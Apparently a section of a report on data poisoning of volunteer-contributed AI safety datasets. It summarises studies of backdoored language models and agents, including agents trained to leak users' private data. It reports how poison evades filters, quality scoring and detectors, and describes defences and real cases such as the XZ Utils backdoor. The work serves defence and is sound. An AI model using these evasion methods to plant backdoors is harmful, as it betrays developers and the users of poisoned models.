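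The studies suggest that the effect of clean data depends on when the model sees it and how closely it resembles the poison. Clean data that comes after the poison can gradually remove a backdoor, but clean data mixed in with the poison may do nothing, or may strengthen the backdoor if it has the same format as the poison. A volunteer dataset usually has one format, so the honest contributions could provide the contrast that a backdoor needs. This is an inference from small experiments, in which Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and an image classifier, with data they had built for the purpose.

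The result shows that a project can miss poisoning if it checks a suspected contributor's items by training a small model on them alone and looking for odd behaviour. If the project finds none, it should repeat the test with the suspect items mixed into the rest of the dataset.

### Benchmarks as carriers

Training on test questions raises a model's score, which gives developers a reason to do it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied how an attacker could exploit this. Their attack, BenchDoor, must both plant a backdoor and raise the model's benchmark score, so that a developer who tries the data will want to keep it.

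They tested five scenarios on three benchmarks. One tests general knowledge, another tests whether a model can tell if a tweet is positive or negative, and the third, FalseReject, measures whether a chatbot needlessly refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They ran each scenario and benchmark with two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, for a total of 30 combinations. The attacker poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data, depending on the benchmark. Each row of the table gives the range over six combinations.

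| What the attacker controls and what the developer does | Rise in benchmark score (percentage points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker poisons training data; developer trains on it and tests on a clean benchmark | 2 to 37 | 92% to 100% |
| Attacker poisons the test set; developer trains on it directly | 19 to 53 | 87% to 100% |
| Attacker poisons the test set; developer trains on rewritten versions | 19 to 43 | 94% to 100% |
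| As above, but developer removes rewritten items that are too similar to the test | 17 to 42 | 90% to 100% |
| Attacker controls both training data and test set; developer keeps them separate | 15 to 47 | 82% to 100% |

To keep test scores accurate, developers compare the wording of training items with that of test items and remove those that are similar, a step they call decontamination. It offered no protection here because a rewritten item can have new wording and still carry the trigger. Rewriting removed some kinds of trigger almost completely but left others in nearly every item.

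The backdoor for FalseReject shows how poisoning could harm people without making a chatbot say anything dangerous. The poisoned model refused harmless requests for help on certain health subjects, even though its score for answering harmless requests went up. In the clean-benchmark scenario, the test had no questions on those subjects, so the refusals could not lower the score.

The gains in score are less impressive than they look, because a model that trains on the test questions will do better on the test, and in some scenarios the benchmark counted the poisoned answers as correct. When the benchmark was clean, adding more poison reduced the gain, which suggests that the gain came from the data the attacker had left unaltered. An attacker can therefore offer a mostly good dataset and rely on the good part to persuade developers to adopt all of it. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether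 any developer would adopt such data.

Smaller amounts of poison gave mixed results. For the tweets, 100 poisoned items in a training set of 10,000 produced at least 99% success when the attacker controlled the training data. When the developer built the training data from a poisoned test set of 2,500 tweets, success stayed below 8% even with 2% of the items poisoned. The researchers suspect that repeating or rewriting a few items gives the model too narrow a range of examples. When 10% of the test set (250 tweets) was poisoned, all of these scenarios reached 100% success. The number of poisoned items in the training data therefore cannot fully explain the results, and their variety seems to matter too.

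BenchDoor was much weaker when the developer trained with DPO. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% for one model and 7% for another. Both models had learned to rate the poisoned response above the clean one in about 99% of the training pairs, but they seldom wrote such responses to new prompts. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% under DPO with far less poison, although their attack used a different trigger and a different behaviour. An attack success rate from one study therefore does not reliably predict the success of another attack. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between the scenarios may be due to chance.

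### How much the model matters

A project cannot know which models people will train on its data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to try to make the model insert a chosen kind of content, such as a particular country or year, whenever it did one kind of task, which served as the trigger.

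The table gives the results for writing poems. The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the inserted content and how the poisoned examples presented it.

| Model | Average success over 16 versions | Success of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
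| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% |

Success rates varied more between versions of the attack than between models. On every model, the best version succeeded much more often than the average one, so a developer who tests a defence against a single version could easily underestimate the danger. Success also fell as answers got longer, from 34% for answers of about 100 words to 12% for 1,000 words.

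Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. The chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks on average, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its vulnerability. The two largest models had the highest averages, but both belong to the Qwen family and the larger of them did worse than the smaller. These results are too little evidence to predict what would happen in the much larger models that leading companies probably use.

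### From a contributed item to a trained model

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned items directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them accepted by a project and then hope that a developer trained on them. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned data into a training set has always been a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

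Moderately strict steps can combine to create a large obstacle. Suppose an attack needs 250 items in the training data, the project accepts 30% of hostile submissions, and a developer trains on a random half of the dataset. The attacker would have to submit about 1,670 items, which would take 34 accounts if the project limited each account to 50 submissions. Copies of the dataset in other collections would make the attack easier, because the model might see each item more than once.

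If the developer doesn't use the dataset, poisoned items won't affect the model, however many there are. Some models are exposed to test questions more than others, so an attacker can't be sure that a project's data will reach a model. An attacker who loses little by failing may still try.

Most of the experiments also gave the attacker control of both the prompt and the response that the model learned from. Contributors to safety evaluations often control less. Some supply only prompts, and the volunteers in the invented project only label text that somebody else chose. Those volunteers could still do harm by mislabelling responses that share a feature, such as subject or style, if a developer later trained a safety filter on the labels. None of these studies measured how many wrong labels that would take when a panel of five has to agree.

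## Tests of filters, audits and robust training against poisoned data

The cheapest defence against poisoning is to screen contributions automatically before accepting them. Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the filter flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

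A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter scores close to 0 if either number is very low.

### Filtering contributions as they arrive

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested four filters on the kind of data a volunteer project might collect. They mixed 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers with 100 poisoned examples, which looked like normal mathematics exercises but were designed to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions.

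Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag whatever differs most from it. The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a real project would not know. The fourth filter was a language model that judged whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy.

An anomaly detector applied only to the answers performed best, with a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 score of 0.378. These figures are consistent with a filter that flagged about 103 answers, 38 of them poisoned, and missed another 60 poisoned answers. The same detector found no poisoned examples when applied only to the questions. The language-model judge had an F1 score of 0.024. It apparently flagged about 235 examples, four of them poisoned, which is no better than picking at random.

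The 60 missed examples could still do damage. In another of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions that one model revealed almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

Ready-made safety filters did no better on most of the data in a study of AI agents, systems that browse websites and use software tools. Developers train agents on traces, records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces so that a trigger would make an agent trained on them send a user's private information to an outside server. They then ran the traces through four guardrail models, which companies use to detect unsafe content. The table gives the results for web browsing.

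| Guardrail model | Poison added directly: caught | Clean traces wrongly flagged | Poison from altered web pages: caught | Clean traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 69.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean traces about as often as poisoned ones. In a second set, from simulated customer service, it flagged about half of the clean traces because they contained addresses and card numbers.

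AprielGuard did well only on traces where the agent collecting the data had obeyed commands the attacker hid in web pages. Those commands stayed in the traces, so the filter had openly suspicious text to detect. Even then, it would have missed about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces, more than the 225 with which the backdoor began to work in the direct attack.

A weak filter can still stop an attacker who has barely enough poisoned data. In the customer-service tests, the backdoor worked 97% of the time with 100 poisoned traces, 1% of the time with 80 and never with 40. A filter that caught only 20 of the 100 would therefore have almost stopped the attack. But the attacker could submit more poisoned traces to compensate, so the defense also needs a limit on how much each account can contribute.

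In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters under much more favourable conditions. They told a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to about 52,000 general prompts. They then removed every answer that referred to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target when asked for a favourite.

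One filter was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the target, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. One flagged example was a list of things people forget to buy for a party, presumably because it included the British term "bin liners". Similar filters had caught every example of an older attack that used an odd trigger phrase. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the new attack but did not stop it. For instance, one model still named Ronald Reagan as a favourite 24% of the time, compared with 78% when the only defence was to delete a random tenth of the data.

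This attack would be hard for an ordinary contributor to carry out, because its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, and in most of the tests every example was poisoned. The backdoors, by contrast, took about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset. The result matters more to developers who accept a whole dataset from one source.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

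### When quality scores favour the poison

Many developers score their training examples for quality and keep only the best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested whether this removes poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, discarded those that a scoring model rated lowest, and trained three chat models on the rest. The poison was meant to weaken the models' safeguards in general, without a trigger. Another model then rated each chat model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

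The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 1.28 before this training. Some of the poisoned examples were openly harmful, and the researchers had rewritten others to score highly for quality.

| Share of data discarded | Openly harmful examples left | Harmfulness score | Rewritten examples left | Harmfulness score | Score with clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4.64 | 100 | 3.94 | 2.74 |
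| 10% | 30 | 4.28 | 100 | 3.71 | 2.92 |
| 30% | 6 | 3.09 | 100 | 3.85 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.20 | 100 | 3.95 | 2.45 |
| 70% | 6 | 3.07 | 100 | 3.96 | 2.22 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.69 | 91 | 4.01 | 1.73 |

Clean data also made the model less safe, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Selection worked well against openly harmful examples, but it made matters worse against the rewritten ones because it discarded clean examples and kept most of the poisoned ones. After a 90% cut, 91 of the roughly 200 remaining examples were poisoned, which raised the poisoned share from 5% to about 46%.

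More than 90% of the rewritten examples also remained after the strictest filtering in the tests on the other two models. The researchers had written them to score well with one scoring model, but they also passed selection by two others more often than openly harmful examples did. A volunteer project that automatically accepts only the highest-scoring contributions would likewise give attackers a score to aim for.

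### How many items an audit must check

A project can also have people check a random sample of what the filters let through. If k of the N items in a dataset are poisoned, the chance that m random checks include at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If k of N items are poisoned, the project needs to check m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − k/N) randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item. That is 119 checks for 250 poisoned items among 10,000, and about 12,000 checks for 250 among a million.

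These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they check. If they recognise only a share r of them, r × k replaces k in the formula. Reviewers who spot one in ten poisoned items would need about 1,200 checks in the smaller dataset and 120,000 in the larger. Furukawa and Oprea's language-model judge caught about 4% of poisoned items, and reviewers who did no better would need about 3,000 checks in the smaller dataset. If poisoned items look exactly like honestly contributed ones, r is zero and checking more items will not help.

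It is uncertain how well human reviewers would spot poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless but did not formally test human reviewers. A project could estimate r by hiding harmless imitations of known attacks in the audit and counting how many the reviewers report. The estimate would apply only to attacks that resemble the imitations.

If an audit of 500 randomly chosen items finds no poison, the project can be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of the data is recognisably poisoned. That still allows up to about 60 such items in a dataset of 10,000, which may be too few for many attacks, but up to about 6,000 in a dataset of a million.

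An audit that finds poisoned items removes only a few of them. The 119 checks would turn up about three of the 250 on average, so the project would still have to trace the rest.

### Looking for poison inside a trained model

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it gives an answer. Poisoned data that looks normal to a person may still stand out in these representations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used them to find poisoned images.

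1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, such as "bird", calculate the average representation r̄ of all the images with that label.
3. Find the direction v in which the representations differ most from this average.
4. Give each image i an outlier score of ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its representation.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

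Each poisoned image carried a small mark and a wrong label. The mark reliably predicted the label, so the network learned to emphasise it. As a result, a calculation on the network's internal representations separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, but the same calculation on the original pixels did not.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In the eight main tests with 500 poisoned images, the first network gave the attacker's answer on 90% to 100% of marked test images. The method left at most seven poisoned images in the data, and the new network gave the attacker's answer about as rarely as one trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, the method missed up to 57, but the backdoor still almost disappeared.

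The method requires an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, and it removes one and a half times that number from every label. To catch 250 poisoned images under one label, it would discard about 375 from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed in these tests, but a safety project might lose rare and valuable examples because they also look unusual.

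The mathematical guarantee also weakens as poison becomes rarer. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate poisoned and clean images if the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The proof therefore requires the averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the images under a label are poisoned, and about 77σ apart if 0.1% are. The method may work with less separation, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

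A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the method on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers specified which label to inspect and let the method flag 135 of 800 images, when 100 of the 800 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of labels and almost half of them for the easiest pair.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned data to get past five anomaly detectors. They placed the poisoned points close together to evade detectors that flag isolated points. For detectors that measure distance from the average, they searched for the most damaging points within the permitted distance. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

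Koh and colleagues tried to make simple classifiers less accurate. They did not try to plant backdoors or test spectral signatures. Their attacker also knew the clean data and the defender's training method, which is more than most contributors would know. But the older attacks they tried all failed against the same detectors, so the new attacks succeeded because they were adapted to the defence.

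*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process computer code, where poisoning 1% of the training data produced a backdoor that always worked. Draganov and colleagues tried the method on their own data, poisoned with hidden preferences for the United Kingdom and other targets, and it did no better than deleting a random tenth of the data. The test was unusually hard because every example was poisoned, which left no clean majority for comparison. The researchers also took the representations from a general-purpose language model, whereas the original method depends on a network that has already learned the trigger.

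Other detectors inspect the finished model and do not need its training data. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents one for models that link pictures with text. When the researchers trained backdoored models to suppress the sign it looks for, the detector still found 97.5% of them at one level of suppression.

The detector in *CSO-LLM* (2026) did less well against an adaptive attacker. The researchers backdoored small language models that classify text as positive or negative, using positive words as triggers. One version of the detector caught eight of the ten models with a one-word trigger and another caught all ten, but neither caught any of the ten models with a two-word trigger. The two-word triggers made the backdoors less secret, because other words often set them off too. A simple filter that removed out-of-place words from the input stopped the two-word triggers but lowered accuracy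 by 4%.

Detectors can also fail by raising too many false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that monitors how a model's activity relates to the changes made during its training. It caught every attack but also flagged between 97% and 100% of harmless tasks. They attribute the false alarms to the clean examples used to set up the detector, which did not closely resemble the tasks it was tested on.

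Questioning a model can reveal a preference that it always shows. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things, a judge flagged a problem in 100% of tests on openly biased models and 30% of tests on clean ones. The questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

### Training many models that vote

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed set of labels. The method would suit a safety filter whose labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

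The developer assigns each training item to a group using a fixed calculation on the item's content, so its group doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. Adding one poisoned item changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a chatbot response, with 800 for "unsafe" and 200 for "safe", a lead of 600. Each poisoned item can take one vote from the winner and give it to the other side, so it reduces the lead by two. The number of added items that cannot change the result is

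(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If "safe" would win a tie, the prediction withstands 299 poisoned items. This guarantee is called a certificate, and it holds however cleverly the attacker designs them. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in a different group. The same lead therefore covers only 149 altered items.

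The disadvantage is that each model trains on very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits. They also tested a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. In this variant, every model can learn from all the images but only its own group's labels. The median certificate in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

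| Images | Number of models | Accuracy | Median certificate (images added or removed) | Accuracy of label variant | Median certificate (labels changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 96% | 448 | 96% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93% | 509 | 94% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45% | none | 89% | 392 |

With 1,000 models, each trained on only about 50 CIFAR-10 images, the vote was wrong more than half the time, and a certificate is of little use when the prediction is wrong.

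The label variant looks more promising for the invented project, whose volunteers only label responses that somebody else chose. But if each model needed 200 labels, the project's 10,000 labels could train only 50 models, and even a unanimous vote would withstand no more than 25 changed labels. Under random assignment, 100 Sybil accounts could control the labels of about 86 responses. The project would therefore need more labels, or models that can learn from fewer of them.

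The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot. The models in these experiments took minutes or less to train, but training 1,000 large language models would be extremely expensive. There is no obvious way to count votes when every model writes a different paragraph. The certificate's limit applies to items rather than contributors, so an attacker with six accounts and 50 items per account could add 300 items, one more than the example can withstand.

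### Tracing and removing bad contributions

Some poisoned data will probably get through, so a project should prepare to remove it. A digital signature on each release lets users confirm that nobody has altered the data since the project signed it, but not that the data was sound when it was signed.

Delayed release means holding new items, perhaps for a month, before adding them to the public dataset. During that time other contributors can report problems, and staff may notice that many accounts were opened around the same time or submitted similar material. The delay does little against a patient attacker whose items look normal. None of the experiments described above tested signatures or delays, so the argument for them is based only on how they work.

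Once the staff have used provenance records to trace a poisoned item to an account, they can retrain the faulty model without that account's items and see whether the fault disappears. The result is stronger evidence than the items' appearance, but this test can wrongly clear an account that worked with others. Suppose five accounts each submitted 50 poisoned items and the backdoor needs 150 to work. Removing any one account's items leaves 200, so the backdoor will still work and each account will look innocent. The staff should therefore also retrain without the items from groups of accounts that seem linked.

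When no contributor is under suspicion, retraining the model once without each contributor's data would take far too long, so researchers are looking for ways to narrow the search. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether the change that a training example makes to a model resembles the change associated with the model's harmful answers. If the resemblance is reliable, reviewers could use it to decide which examples to examine first.

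Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment on federated training, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The poison made up less than 10% of the data and was spread among honest participants. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to detect malicious participants failed to detect it. In a volunteer project, honest people might copy poisoned text from the same website. Provenance records should therefore include where the text came from as well as who submitted it.

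The evidence favours training a new model over trying to remove a backdoor from a poisoned one. Tran and colleagues almost eliminated their backdoors by deleting the flagged images and training a new network, even when a few dozen poisoned images remained. When Boisvert and colleagues continued training poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% of the time in web browsing. Rewarding the agents for completing tasks did not remove it either, because an agent could leak the user's information and still complete the task.

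In the tests of further training on clean data, a quarter or half of these agents' original training data was poisoned, which is an extreme case. Earlier experiments showed that clean training can weaken or remove a lighter backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone. It is safer to take a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the suspect data and train that copy on the corrected dataset.

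Voting models would reduce the retraining needed to remove a contributor's data. Each item affects only one model, so removing 50 items would mean retraining at most 50 of the 1,000 models. The developer of a single large model may have to repeat the whole training run, and some will decide that this is too expensive. A project can at least make the decision easier by publishing a list of withdrawn items with every new version, with the reason for each withdrawal, so that developers can check whether their copy contains them.

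## Reported cases of manipulation in open volunteer projects

Experimenters who poison a dataset know exactly what they added, but the people running a live project have to notice tampering and then work out what happened from whatever records they kept. Wildlife databases, open-source software and Wikipedia offer detailed examples. None is an AI safety dataset, but all have accepted work from strangers for many years.

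### Wildlife photographs altered by AI

A photograph on iNaturalist appeared to show a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil, where nobody had ever reported this North American species. The bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, the photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool added parts of a blackbird. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* reports that somebody noticed the error and iNaturalist hid the image. The published accounts don't date the upload or the discovery, so it is unclear how long the false record stood.

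The ecologist Alexander Lees and colleagues, some of them iNaturalist staff, discussed the problem in a July 2026 commentary in Nature Ecology & Evolution, *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*. They also deliberately reproduced the error by giving Google's Gemini a genuine photograph of an epaulet oriole with the instruction "make this look better". The resulting image closely resembled a red-winged blackbird. eBird reprints the pictures in its policy on AI images, with the commentary's warning that the result would probably fool both expert ornithologists and image-recognition software. The photographer's request in the press reports is so similar to this instruction that reporters may have confused the two, but Ryan treats them as separate events.

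The photographer seems to have wanted only a nicer picture. Tony Iwane of iNaturalist, who co-wrote the commentary, thinks most cases of this kind are unlikely to be malicious. iNaturalist tells its users that people who edit photographs in these ways almost always do so in good faith, often without realising that scientists will use them as evidence. Checking a contributor's reputation would therefore help little, because someone with years of accurate sightings can make this mistake.

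Smaller alterations are harder to notice. In one of eBird's examples, an "enhancement" tool removed the food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill, invented a new lower bill and added a dark stripe that the species doesn't have. eBird admits that its curators could easily miss these changes. Merlin, a bird identification app, is trained on the same archive. Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, points out that false pictures could make such apps less accurate, which would lead well-meaning users to submit more false records.

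Complete inventions are rarer. In November 2025, a picture on a Scottish birding site seemed to show a willow tit, which is extremely rare in that part of the country, until Lees noticed its deformed feet and beak. Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist, found two AI-generated mantises on iNaturalist within about six months. The first had impossible anatomy. In *Synthetic Species in Practice*, Anderson (2026) describes the second as much more plausible and warns that non-specialists might not spot such a fake. Anderson, who had made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, recognised the second fake from details of the head, antennae and markings.

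### Why the number of flagged images is not a rate

Researchers have found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, on the Brazilian site WikiAves and in eBird's media archive, the Macaulay Library, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. iNaturalist users have flagged about 1,400 of the site's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000, including about 600 as fully generated.

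This figure covers only problems that somebody noticed and reported. According to the commentary, "some or even many such images may go undetected". iNaturalist could get a better estimate from a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. If experts examined 3,000 random images and found no alterations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all images were recognisably altered, which would still allow for about 610,000 altered images.

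Some fakes go undetected for decades. Ryan describes the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with blue spots that a London collector received as a gift in the early 1700s. Carl Linnaeus included it in a book in 1763. Another entomologist later looked closely and realised that somebody had painted the spots on a common brimstone. Experts had believed it was real for more than half a century, and any count of known fakes during those years would have left it out.

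Even an accurate rate would be a poor measure of the damage, because a single false blackbird record can extend the species' apparent range by thousands of kilometres, while an over-sharpened picture of a pigeon in a city park changes nothing. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one participant advises researchers to wait for independent confirmation before believing any surprising record. Users there also describe checking whether the season, habitat and background fit the species, and then looking through the account's other records for contradictions.

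### What the wildlife platforms changed

iNaturalist handles generated and edited pictures differently. When a user flags a picture as wholly or mostly AI-generated, the site hides it and downgrades the sighting to "casual", as iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains. If the picture is mostly real but no longer accurate, users can instead vote that it misrepresents the animal or scene, which can also make the sighting casual. The site usually warns people before suspending them, unless they are clearly malicious or are posting generated content on a large scale.

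eBird uses two tags. A photograph tagged "Over-edited" stays public with a warning about its reliability, and the contributor can replace it with a less edited version. Only the contributor and staff can see a picture tagged "Artificial". A contributor who corrects a single mistake faces no further consequences, but repeated offences can lead eBird to hide all of the account's records. It has no tolerance for deliberate falsification, and treats a rare-bird record that rests on a generated image as falsified.

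iNaturalist accepts AI noise reduction in photographs, while eBird allows only very light use because the default settings of many tools can add feathers that were not in the original image. eBird also bans noise reduction in sound recordings. Someone who follows one site's rules could therefore unknowingly break the other's.

Both policies depend mainly on people noticing alterations. Lees and colleagues also want platforms to authenticate images and check their metadata, such as the camera settings stored in the file. Users on the iNaturalist forum point out that ordinary metadata is easy to fake. A newer standard, C2PA, attaches a tamper-evident edit history to a picture, but one participant notes that iNaturalist's upload process removes it. The best evidence is then the original file, which only the photographer has.

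A similar accident could easily happen in a safety dataset. A volunteer might ask a chatbot to fix the spelling in a conversation before submitting it, and the chatbot might also correct the wrong dose that made the conversation dangerous. Staff who saw only the edited version would have no reason to suspect a change. They could ask contributors to submit the original text with any edited version and compare the two automatically.

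### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented attack on an open project involved XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan took control of the project.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
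| February 2022 | Collin accepts one of Jia Tan's changes |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan begins adding changes directly, without needing Collin to accept them |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release and redirects reports from an automated bug-finding service |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and publishes a version that contains it |
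| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovers the backdoor |

The accounts that pressed Collin used email addresses that appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably Sybil accounts. They never submitted anything malicious, but they made Collin, an overworked volunteer, feel that he was letting people down, which made the helpful newcomer seem like the obvious solution.

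This backdoor, which was in ordinary software rather than a trained model, would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund found the cause about five weeks after the bad version's release, when it had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

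The discovery was lucky, since a better-written backdoor might not have slowed the logins at all. This is a general problem with learning from known attacks, which may be clumsier than undetected ones.

### What good work proves about a contributor

Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of the changes were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which need less expertise than code and attract less scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions. A reputation score based on this record would have been high until the attack, much as the simulated attackers who voted honestly most of the time earned high weights.

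Good work is evidence of skill and commitment, but a patient attacker has both. Promoting volunteers for sustained effort could even raise the share of attackers among maintainers. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people make a first contribution to a project, two of them are hostile, and only ten people stay long enough to become maintainers. If both hostile contributors are among the ten, because they have a strong reason to persist, the hostile share rises from 0.2% to 20%. In reality, nearly all long-serving volunteers are probably honest. Przymus and Durieux stress that Jia Tan's behaviour was very hard to distinguish from an enthusiast's, and that treating every enthusiast as a suspect would drive away the people a project needs most.

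Limiting what any trusted person can do alone seems more practical. A closed list of contributors, like the one Inspect Evals now uses for code changes, would not have stopped Jia Tan, who would have been on it. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have made the attack harder, although Jia Tan might have supplied that person too.

Jia Tan put most of the backdoor in the software's test files, which reviewers had little reason to read closely because such files often look like nonsense. The part that activated it was in the package Jia Tan prepared for release but not in the public source code. A safety evaluation consists of test items, and reviewers may skim the longest or strangest ones. A project can at least generate each release automatically from the items that reviewers approved, so that anyone can repeat the process and check that the result is identical.

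Jia Tan also became the contact for bug reports, and so could hear early warnings and explain them away. When the backdoor caused errors in a testing tool, Jia Tan published a false fix and then quietly updated the backdoor. Reports of faulty items should therefore go to at least two independent people.

The cleanup took much longer than the discovery. GitHub, the site that hosted the code, suspended both maintainers and restored Collin's account five days later. Collin then had to re-examine almost three years of changes. He removed some that were not malicious, including all those connected with a feature the backdoor had used, because they made the software harder to maintain. A long-term contributor became the second maintainer, and the project is now more active than before Jia Tan arrived.

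Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody can build a reputation by running a grammar checker. This matters more now that AI models can produce months of competent routine work in an afternoon. Jia Tan took more than two years to gain trust and attack, but an attacker could now much more quickly fool a project that bases trust on the amount of work someone contributes.

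### Flawed patches sent to Linux reviewers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two false identities to send five patches, or proposed code changes, to developers of the Linux kernel. The patch dates that the developer Machek quoted on the kernel mailing list run from 4 to 21 August. The researchers wanted to test whether reviewers would accept fixes that secretly introduced a flaw, but only three of the patches contained one. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that another was an ordinary bug fix and that the researchers botched the flaw they meant to put in the fifth.

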